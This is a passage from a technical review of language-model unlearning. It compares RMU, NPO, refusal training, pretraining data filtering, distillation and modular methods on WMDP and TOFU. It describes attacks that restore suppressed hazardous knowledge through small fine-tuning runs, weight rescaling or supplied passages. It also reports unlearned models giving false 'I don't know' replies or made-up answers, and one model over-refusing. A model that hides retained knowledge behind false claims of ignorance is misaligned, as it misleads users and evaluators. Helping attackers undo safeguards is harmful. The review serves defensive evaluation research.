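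The random version works only if the vector stays the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new vector at every step for Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. The new vectors pulled the activations in conflicting directions, so the changes cancelled out. Keeping the vector fixed makes RMU effective, but it also leaves a single direction that a recovery test can remove.

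They concede that their methods may amount to "superficial masking" instead of erasing knowledge from the weights. That would apply to both the random vector, which hides the answer in noise, and the refusal direction, which makes the model decline. RMU and refusal training can therefore both suppress knowledge, but by different mechanisms. A test that switches off only one of those mechanisms can't show that a model has lost the knowledge, because the other may still be hiding it.

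## How does a model that never learned the material behave?

A refusal-trained model shows what a recovery test's results look like when knowledge is suppressed. Interpreting the test also requires a model that never had the knowledge, because retraining can teach new answers as well as restore old ones. WMDP's biology forget set includes the papers experts used to write the questions, so even a model that never had the knowledge could learn some answers from it. Suppose an unlearned model gains 20 points when retrained on those papers. That would look like recovery if the model that never had the knowledge gained only 5 points from the same retraining, but like ordinary learning if that model also gained 20.

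TOFU's reference model, which never learned the material, takes one extra fine-tuning run to make. Deeb and Roger's similar control for their invented birthdays scored 31.2%. For WMDP, getting such a model means pretraining one from scratch without the hazardous texts, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. Each of their models took about five days to train on 128 high-end graphics processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

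### Pretraining without the hazardous documents

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biology papers. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a short final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and let almost half of them back in.

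| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about 40% on the ordinary questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, partly because many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question. The second column of scores leaves those questions out. For the third column, O'Brien and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately, adjusted for length, instead of showing the model the options together. The filtered models then fell to about the level of guessing, though this format is harder for the unfiltered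 model too.

Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 such questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The RMU, NPO and refusal-trained versions of Zephyr-7B scored below 30% on WMDP, lower than the filtered models, which had read very little of the material. Zephyr is a different model, but O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in their own study when they tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. After they applied it to the unfiltered model, that model's multiple-choice scores were slightly lower than those of the filtered models. A score near 25% may therefore mean that a method has also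 disrupted the ability to make educated guesses.

Recovered shares have the same problem. Suppose unlearning lowers the unfiltered model's score from 52.8% to 27%, and a recovery test raises it to 40%. The recovered share is 50%, but the model scores no better than one that never read the papers, so it may have regained only its skill at guessing. A share of about half, like NPO's 51% after fine-tuning on five forget-set samples, is therefore weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seems. RMU's 94% is much harder to explain as better guessing alone.

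### Relearning curves

A relearning curve plots performance on the forget topic against the amount of retraining. If the knowledge is suppressed, the curve should jump back towards its old level almost at once and then flatten. If the knowledge is missing, it should climb about as fast as it would for any new material. An unlearned model's curve could lie anywhere between the two.

On WMDP biology, accuracy jumps at the start of retraining for both refusal-trained and RMU models. With five samples, Łucki and colleagues recovered 81% of the lost accuracy from their refusal-trained model and 94% from RMU. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on all 24,453 papers in the forget set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The two studies used different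 models and training settings, so their curves aren't directly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between five samples and tens of thousands of papers.

Training on unrelated text more clearly separates models that never learned the material from models that learned it but had it suppressed, because such text can't teach the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU did in Zephyr-7B after training on arithmetic. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

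Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared RMU directly with leaving the material out of training. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles, and applied RMU to a model trained on all of it. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the original did. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the RMU model, 85 million for the model trained without biology articles, and 92 million for one whose training also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

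Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the training set, or about 137 million. The filtered models thus had to train on about two thirds as much biology as the original model had, while the RMU model needed about a tenth as much. In this experiment, most of the gap between suppressing knowledge and never having learned it remained after RMU.

### Can a model become ignorant by imitating one?

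Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning made a model's outputs match those of a model that had never learned the material. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

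Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model on the same text. This network relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had the same target and training text, so the difference in their relearning speed must come from what was already in the bilingual model's weights. The pattern was the same in models with 300 million parameters, where the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division. They tried ten learning rates for each model and compared the models at their fastest relearning, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain the result.

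Real unlearning methods only approximate the outputs of an ignorant model. The bilingual model matched those outputs almost perfectly, yet it still relearned the material faster than a model that had never learned it. Good outputs therefore don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, whether training rewards refusals, penalises the true answer or makes the model imitate an ignorant one.

Some unlearned models don't resemble ignorant ones even in their outputs. GradDiff raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to more than 30, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a trillion. Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of only about 12. A model that had never read Korean couldn't avoid the correct tokens so reliably.

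### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The randomly initialised imitator relearned slowly, which suggested distillation as a remedy. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has been through unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student should learn what the teacher still expresses without learning the knowledge the teacher suppresses.

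Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, a method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on forget-set text. Without distillation, all three models relearned quickly. The distilled students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the model that had never seen the material. Because a student can only be as good as its teacher's outputs, RMU did worst in arithmetic. It had cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 62%, whereas MaxEnt kept 80%, and RMU also left more of the unwanted skill in place.

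Training a new network costs about as much as pretraining did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The larger α is, the less of the old model remains and the more distillation it takes to repair the damage. They measured the benefit by where UNDO's relearned performance falls between the two controls:

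robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Each P is performance on the forget topic after retraining. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 80%, the never-trained model 20% and the UNDO model 35%. The robustness is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75, so UNDO has closed three quarters of the gap between the other two models. At its strongest setting, UNDO closed the gap with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

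The results on WMDP are less convincing. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining. UNDO with α = 0.25 made both RMU and MaxEnt harder to reverse, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, which worked well in the language and arithmetic experiments, MMLU accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. There was also no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so nobody knows how much of the gap UNDO closed.

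Unlearning and refusal training may differ in practice when the model is distilled. A model trained to decline questions about virology can probably still predict the next word of a virology paper well, so a student that imitated it on such papers would acquire the knowledge. RMU and GradDiff disrupt predictions on the papers themselves, which leaves the student less to copy. If so, they would be better starting points for removal than refusal training, even though retraining undoes them just as easily. This is a conjecture, because Lee and colleagues didn't test a refusal-trained teacher.

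### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

When pretraining data is filtered, the model still learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues developed an alternative, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted topic before pretraining. In their Wikipedia model, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each block. Articles labelled as biology could update only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switched those weights off, so the model learned to work without them. After pretraining, Shilov and colleagues set those weights to zero.

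The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as under the stricter filter and seven times as many as under RMU. It was slightly worse at general text than an ordinary model, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute. That weakness may explain part of its early resistance to relearning. Its relearning curve converged in the later stages with that of a filtered model of similar general ability.

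SGTM's main advantage appears when the labels are wrong. In a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The unlabelled text had mostly updated the weights that already specialised in Spanish.

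Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to an 800-million-parameter model, and the developer can switch each one off. They tried to restore the knowledge by retraining on about half a million tokens per topic, and report that GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and substantially better than unlearning after pretraining. This attack was small, and they expect a much larger one to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

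Their results also show how much a model can learn about a topic from related text. In a test with children's stories, they trained a model without three of the 48 categories, including stories about deadlines. It still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because the other stories had taught it most of what it needed. GRAM with the matching modules switched off reached 61%. That result should be compared with the 65% reached without training on deadline stories, rather than with zero.

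SGTM and GRAM come close to matching a model that never learned the material, but only if the developer chooses the topics before pretraining. Among the methods in these studies that start from a finished model, only distillation matched such a model, and only for Korean and arithmetic in very small models.

### What does a gap in relearning speed show?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the natural inference that a model still has some of the information if it relearns faster than one that never learned the material. The paper describes an experiment on O'Brien and colleagues' models that involves queries and keys, two sets of numbers that an attention layer multiplies to compare tokens. Making the queries larger and the keys smaller by the same factor leaves the product, and so the model's outputs, unchanged, but it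 changes how strongly each training step acts on the model.

After 293 updates, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the examples it was retrained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. With rescaled weights, the filtered model reached 69.3%, although rescaling added no knowledge. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered model did without rescaling. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, and an attacker could make a filtered model learn faster without extra data.

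This weakens the inference that a model that relearns quickly still had the knowledge, but it doesn't overturn every result. A difference in scale can't explain why unrelated Wikipedia text restored the circuit-broken models but not the filtered ones. Deeb and Roger's test is also less vulnerable to this problem, because rescaling can't help a model guess a date that it has never read and can't infer from the others. Lee and colleagues' search over learning rates gives some protection, though a single learning rate can't correct for weights that are badly scaled relative to each other.

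A model that relearns material slowly isn't necessarily ignorant of it. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and examines whether the filtered-out texts could be used to make a model even harder to retrain than filtering does. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding biology documents rewritten with false information. Their models may have relearned slightly more slowly, but their WMDP scores often rose, possibly because the documents made them better at guessing answers to biology questions.

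### How ignorant are these models?

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. The filtered models were therefore trained on a little of the hazardous material and missed a good deal of harmless science, so they are a close but imperfect approximation of a model that never learned the material.

These models are also small and far less capable than current ones, so their behaviour may not carry over. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) had the same problem, so it withheld medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Encouragingly, Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering set larger models back more on the withheld topics.

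None of these studies compared a refusal-trained model with one that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues left out the usual instruction-following training, so their models had no refusals to study. But they have published the models, so other researchers could train one copy of the unfiltered model to refuse, apply RMU or NPO to other copies, and compare their relearning curves with those of the filtered models.

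Such a comparison could include a test that gives the model the missing information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. Given the passage, the filtered models did well. An attacker who already has the right document can therefore get answers from a filtered model, although the model then adds less to what the attacker could find out alone. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the passage, until O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned them. A model that only lacks a fact can find it in the passage, so failing this test suggests that something is blocking the topic. Failure doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge, because the models that combined filtering with circuit breaking failed too.

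## What should an unlearned model say when asked?

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't determine what the model writes when a user asks for it. A model that never had the knowledge will often guess, as TOFU's reference model usually does. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B picks the right option on about 65% of WMDP's biology questions. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked it roughly 1,200 WMDP questions in open-ended form. It declined or admitted uncertainty on only 1.9%, so it must have guessed without saying so on many that it couldn't answer. A model with all its virology knowledge removed would probably do the same on virology questions, unless the developer also trained it to respond differently.

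### Four kinds of reply

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how several unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about how the parents of Elvin Mammadov, one of TOFU's invented authors, had influenced his writing. In TOFU, his father is a paramedic and his mother is a lawyer. The RMU model repeated the word "could". The NPO model wrote fluently about a marine biologist and an artist. The model trained with DPO to refuse replied that it wasn't sure it could answer, and the model trained with the paper's own method declined, citing copyright or privacy.

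| Reply | Does it mislead the user? | Does it reveal what the model was meant to forget? |
|---|---|---|
| incoherent text | no, but it looks like a fault | yes, once someone notices which topics trigger it |
| confident error | yes | only to someone who knows the right answer |
| refusal | only if it gives a false reason | yes |
| "I don't know" | only if the model still has the knowledge | less, if the model also admits ignorance on other topics |

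Confident errors are the most dangerous for an ordinary user. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an RMU model was asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks, and made up a description of the drug. A patient who didn't already know about Vioxx would have no reason to doubt the description. RMU therefore doesn't always produce harmless gibberish.

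Of the last two replies in the table, only "I don't know" is a statement about what the model knows. It is false if a little fine-tuning on unrelated text brings the answer back, and it would be false for most of the models studied so far. "I can't help with that" is true whether the model has lost the knowledge or only suppresses it.

Refusals also let an outsider map the forget set by asking many questions and noting which ones the model declines. This does little harm for hazardous biology, since developers say openly that they restrict it. The harm could be much greater for personal data. If someone has asked a company to delete information about them, a refusal on privacy grounds confirms that the information existed.

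### Measuring honesty

Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest if the model stays as useful and honest as before on retained topics and admits its limits on forgotten ones, even when the user rephrases the question or asks again. Under this definition, a model is dishonest if it reconstructs the forgotten answer, invents a substitute or abandons an earlier "I don't know."

Their main measure is the rejection rate, the share of open forget-set questions on which the model declines or states uncertainty. They then ask whether the model is really sure it doesn't know, and count the refusals it stands by. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

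| Zephyr-7B after | Declined at first | Declined and stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU almost never produces an admission of ignorance. The measured rate is 1.4%, and the true rate may be zero, because the refusal detector wrongly flags 2.3% of other replies. Adding IDK+AP produces many refusals, but in more than half of these cases the model stops refusing after one follow-up question.

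The follow-up is a crude test, though. It requires a yes or a no, and a "no" counts as giving way, although it could mean "no, I don't know". Giving way also doesn't show that the model can produce the answer.

ReVa, their own method, works like RMU but replaces the random vector used as the target for hazardous text. To get the new target, they gave the RMU model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular stranger's brain, and told it to admit when it didn't know. They then averaged its activations just before its replies. Refusals became more stable but still grew less frequent under repeated questioning. In a longer test with reworded questions, the rejection rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

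NPO did worse than RMU on honesty and did much more damage. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original. The NPO version of a second model, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another, refused only 0.2% of the open questions.

But when Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the second model's NPO version chose it 71% of the time. They then replaced that option's text with a sentence about the weather in California, and the model still chose it 71% of the time, so the model was avoiding the first four options rather than expressing a lack of knowledge. In another run with the options in random order, an NPO model chose "I don't know" about as often as expected by chance.

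IDK+AP on its own had the opposite problem. The second model declined 15% of the open questions, yet its forced-choice accuracy was 70.7%, almost the same as the original's 71.1%. Gu and colleagues call such refusals deceptive because the model still has the knowledge. That criticism applies to "I don't know" but not to every refusal. Some of the stock replies they used to train IDK+AP stated that the model could not provide information about biological weapons, which doesn't claim ignorance. The rejection rate counts both kinds of reply as honest, so it can't show whether a model describes its knowledge correctly.

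Their verdict on ReVa has the same problem. They conclude that RMU erased the hazardous knowledge because forced-choice accuracy is low, but they did not test whether fine-tuning restores it. Łucki and colleagues' recovery tests on an RMU version of Zephyr-7B suggest that it would. If ReVa leaves that knowledge in place, its "I don't know" is more consistent than the one from IDK+AP but equally false.

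### Training on false answers

Some methods train the model to give a particular false answer instead of the true one. The reply stays fluent, and the developer chooses its content. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* compares this approach with refusal training, gradient ascent and NPO on a benchmark about 200 public figures.

The study measures two side effects. Retain cost is the accuracy lost on retained knowledge divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set, so a value of 0.5 means the model lost half a point on retained knowledge for each point it lost on the forget set. The second measure is the share of cases in which the model does not hallucinate on HaluEval, a general test unrelated to the 200 people.

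| Method | Retain cost, Llama-3-8B | No hallucination, Llama-3-8B | No hallucination, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | – | 71% | 82% |
| gradient ascent | 0.28 | 66% | 77% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 66% | 80% |
| refusal training | 0.44 | 85% | 76% |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.54 | 92% | 72% |
| DPO with a false answer | 0.92 | 45% | 34% |
| fine-tuning on false texts | 1.30 | 38% | 71% |
| AltPO (false answers) | 0.61 | 45% | 57% |

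Training on false answers made both models less truthful about unrelated matters, while gradient ascent and NPO had only a small effect. NPO also leads to confident errors about the forgotten topic, but its loss never rewards a particular falsehood. Learning specific falsehoods seems to make models more likely to make things up in general. Refusal training raised Llama's HaluEval score and lowered Mistral's. Llama's higher score probably doesn't reflect greater truthfulness, since the study's suggested explanation is that the model refused too often and HaluEval rewarded this.

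The study attributes part of the drop in retain performance to contradictions in the training texts. If one text says Stephen King was born in Beijing and another says London, training on them pushes the weights in conflicting directions. Nearly half of the pairs of false texts had conflicting gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true texts. When the false texts were written to agree with each other, almost no pairs had conflicting gradients.

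According to the study, even a few contradictory texts spoil the result, because forget-set accuracy improved only when all the texts agreed. Its retain-cost measure suggests a more gradual effect. Calculated from the original model's scores, the retain cost is about 0.80 when none of the texts are consistent, 0.69 when 90% are, and 0.65 when all are. Consistency therefore helps, but the retain cost is still about twice that of gradient ascent or NPO. Consistency also doesn't make the model more honest, since a consistent false biography is more convincing than a contradictory one.

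### Refusal as an open goal

Several recent methods treat refusal as the proper result of unlearning. RULE and JensUn++ (2026) both train models to refuse, RULE with reinforcement learning. Work presented at the 2026 AAAI conference used knowledge editing, a technique for overwriting individual facts, to replace the original answers with refusals.

*Distinguishable Deletion* tries to combine refusal with erasure. Yang and colleagues start from the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. From these scores z₁, z₂ and so on they compute a quantity called energy:

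E = −log( e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … )

Energy is low when at least one token has a high score, which they interpret as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Their method has two stages:

1. During training, a penalty raises the energy on the forget set above one limit and keeps it below another on the retain set. The limits come from the original model's own scores. The loss also includes the usual retain term.
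2. When the finished model answers a question, a separate check averages the five highest energies in the reply. If the average is above a threshold, the check replaces the whole reply with a stock refusal.

For a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had to forget 5% of TOFU, the average energy was about −12 for forgotten authors and −29 for retained ones, and the threshold was −20.6. The two groups did not overlap.

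However, high energy doesn't prove that the answer is gone. Suppose the two highest token scores are 30 and 28, which gives an energy of about −30. If training subtracts 15 from every token's score, the energy rises to about −15 and the check triggers a refusal. But probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so every token keeps the same probability. A model could in principle satisfy the energy penalty this way and keep its answers intact. Detecting this requires measuring the answers' probabilities.

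The check isn't part of the weights either, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out. The check also picks its refusals at random from a list, and many of them cite copyright, privacy or the law, so the user may get a reason unrelated to why the developer removed the material.

### Refusals and likelihood on TOFU

Yang and colleagues' TOFU results are useful for judging refusal training because they include separate scores for what a model writes and how probable the true answer remains. ROUGE-L scores the reply. Extraction strength measures how much of the true answer the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. A strength of 0.38 means the model must be given, on average, the first 62% of the answer to complete the rest exactly.

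These are the scores after training to forget 10% of the authors:

| Model and method | ROUGE-L | Answer probability | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.007 | 0.385 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.160 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| *Distinguishable Deletion* | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.973 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.292 | 0.867 | 0.760 |
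| NPO | 0.256 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| *Distinguishable Deletion* | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

On Llama, DPO changed the model's replies much more than the probability of the true answer. It removed the true answer from the replies almost completely but lowered its probability by only about 60%. NPO left more of the answer's words in the replies but lowered its probability by 98%. DPO's uneven effect is even clearer on Qwen, where the DPO model could still complete three quarters of the average answer.

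DPO had some effect beyond the refusal. On Llama, extraction strength fell to 0.38 on the forget set but was 0.84 for the retained authors, so the fall was mostly specific to that set. This fits the DPO loss, which pushes against the true answer only to a limited extent. The gap between DPO and NPO matches what Yuan and colleagues found on an older Llama model.

The paper's summary score for erasure hides much of this difference. It combines the three measures above with a version of the truth ratio and treats a lower ratio as better forgetting. By that measure, Llama before any unlearning (0.50) has forgotten more than the DPO model (0.56) or the NPO model (0.64), which makes no sense. With the ratio included, the summary scores out of 10 are 6.1 for DPO, 6.6 for NPO and 9.5 for *Distinguishable Deletion*. Without it, the same formula gives 7.1, 9.3 and 9.8, which puts NPO far ahead of DPO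 and only slightly behind *Distinguishable Deletion*.

The reply-quality score favours refusal by design. A language model grades the replies, and its instructions for scoring relevance give 8 to 10 points to a refusal that mentions the question but at most 3 to a relevant reply that doesn't refuse. The stock refusals in *Distinguishable Deletion* repeat the question in full, so the method's high marks show that the model refuses in the prescribed form but don't measure what it has forgotten.

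### Can a method that trains refusal claim removal?

A method can both remove knowledge and teach the model to refuse. When training includes refusal, a high refusal rate or a low ROUGE score is no evidence of removal, because refusal alone would produce either result. Evidence of removal has to come from tests that a model can't pass just by refusing, such as forced choice or extraction strength.

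The DPO model's extraction strength of 0.76 on Qwen is strong evidence that the model still contained the answers, but NPO's 0.07 doesn't show whether the NPO model did.

Yang and colleagues therefore also retrained their models for one pass over the forget set of a benchmark based on the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 99.6 for reproducing the text and 58.3 for answering questions about it. After retraining, NPO's scores rose from 10.4 to 68.6 for the text and from 12.9 to 46.1 for the questions. The new method's scores rose from zero to only 13.2 and 15.7, the smallest recovery of the six methods compared.

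This is better evidence than any number of refusals, but both scores depend on what the model writes, so the refusal check has to be off during the test. The comparison also leaves out the DPO model, the only refusal-trained model in the main experiments. Finally, retraining on the forget set can teach the model the material again as well as recover what it kept, and the test can't separate the two. Deeb and Roger's test, run on knowledge from pretraining, would avoid that problem.

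Researchers who propose a method with several stages also need to show which stage causes the forgetting. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to Zephyr-7B without RMU, forced-choice accuracy stayed between 64% and 65%, the same as in the untouched model. They describe the resulting refusals as superficial, but the model declined fewer than 3% of the questions. Any forgetting by the combined method must therefore come from RMU. Until someone shows that the knowledge is gone, a model trained this way should say that it can't help with the topic, not that it doesn't know.

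## How should a refusal baseline be built and read?

A refusal-trained model is a fair control only if it differs from the unlearned model in its training objective and nothing else. In most comparisons so far, the models also differed in their training data, how heavily they were trained, or how much general ability they kept. Any of these differences can make knowledge look more or less thoroughly removed.

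### What should match?

Every method should be trained on data in the same format. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues took an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and an RMU model unlearned on documents, and retrained each on both formats. Recovery usually took fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Five retraining questions are therefore a harsher test for a model unlearned on questions than for one unlearned on documents. Łucki and colleagues compared an RMU model trained on documents with NPO and DPO models trained on questions. RMU's loss works on any text, so a researcher could train all the methods on the same questions and answers.

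The refusal baseline should also get as much tuning as the unlearning methods it is compared with. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning experiments. They chose the best trial by forgetting and utility only, because the privacy measures need a reference model that a developer wouldn't normally have. For the same reason, a researcher should fix each method's settings before running any recovery test.

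Matching models on forget score is not enough if their general ability differs, as it did among Łucki and colleagues' three models. Deeb and Roger limited how far performance on the retain set could fall, then compared how much forgetting each method achieved. It would be better to train each method at several strengths and compare models that match on both forget score and general ability. If none match, the researcher can plot one score against the other for each method.

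*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned on WMDP. An RMU model whose internals had changed mainly on the forget topic regained 27 points of accuracy. Models whose internals had also changed a lot on general text regained little because they had already collapsed. Without a check on general ability, these collapsed models would have looked the most robust.

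The target for the forget score should also not be 25% by default. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a hand check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which turned out to be harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that keeps its original 58% accuracy on those 20 and guesses the other 108 scores

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%

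Setting a target score of 25% for every method would reward the loss of harmless knowledge. If a model that never learned the hazardous material is available, its score is a better target.

### Why use two refusal baselines?

IDK training only makes the refusal more probable, whereas DPO also pushes down the true answer. Two studies of TOFU suggest that this matters a great deal. Dorna and colleagues computed a forgetting score from four measures, including the truth ratio. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, looked inside the model instead:

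1. They ran a model that knows the forget set and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. At one layer, they replaced its activations with those of the reference model, let the remaining layers finish, and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell.
3. They repeated this with activations from the unlearned model.
4. They divided the second fall by the first, limited the result to between 0 and 1, and averaged over the layers that carry the knowledge.

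A score of 0 means the unlearned model's activations contain as much information about the answer as they did before unlearning, and 1 means they contain no more than the reference model's.

| Method | Forgetting score (Dorna and colleagues) | Internal erasure (Lee, Kim and Jo) |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| IDK training | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.62 |
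| RMU | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.52 |

On both measures, DPO is close to NPO and RMU, while IDK training is far below all three. A paper could therefore report that unlearning goes much deeper than refusal if its only baseline were IDK training, or that there is no difference if its only baseline were DPO.

The ranking of DPO and NPO isn't firm, because NPO's score rose to about 0.82 when Lee, Kim and Jo also used internal erasure to choose its settings. RMU's score may also be misleading, because RMU replaces the activations with noise, which would ruin the answer in this test even if the later layers still held the knowledge.

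They also found that erasure in one IDK-trained model averaged 0.62 on yes/no questions but less than 0.05 on questions about names, titles and other facts. They suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes/no answer but is unrelated to an answer such as a person's name. A forget set with many yes/no questions would therefore overstate how deeply IDK training erases knowledge, so evaluations should report results by question type.

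### How large is the error?

Deeb and Roger tested each model on 157 held-out questions and ran the test twice with different questions, for 314 in total. The sampling error is largest when accuracy is 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 314) ≈ 0.055

The 95% interval is at most about 5.5 points either way for one accuracy and about 7.8 points for the difference between two. If unlearning lowered accuracy by 30 points, an error of 5.5 points would change the recovered share of that loss by about 18 percentage points.

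This interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and reported the best result over six passes through the data, which pushes the accuracy up slightly. Every control should get the same search as the unlearned model.

When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of the models gets right. For example, out of 157 questions, there might be 30 that only the refusal-trained model gets right and 14 that only the unlearned model does, a difference of 16 questions, or 10 percentage points. If the accuracies are around 55%, treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a margin of error of 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The paired margin of error is 8 points, so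 chance is an unlikely explanation.

None of this covers the variation between training runs. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish two sources of it. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and both the original training and the unlearning have one. With I separately trained starting models and J unlearning runs from each,

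variance of the average result = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where the two σ² are the variances due to each source. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points for training and 3 for unlearning. Ten unlearning runs from one starting model leave an error of 4.1 points, almost all of it from training. Two runs from each of five starting models halve the error to 2.0 points with the same number of unlearning runs. In the image classifiers that Lanyon and colleagues studied most closely, the training seed usually mattered more than the unlearning seed.

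Training new starting models is feasible on TOFU, where fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama took about ten minutes. For knowledge from pretraining, each new starting model requires a new pretraining run, so the practical substitute is to repeat the comparison on several open models. Heavier unlearning probably needs more runs. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), results from four seeds stayed close for the first few unlearning steps and then spread out steadily.

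### The case against current recovery tests

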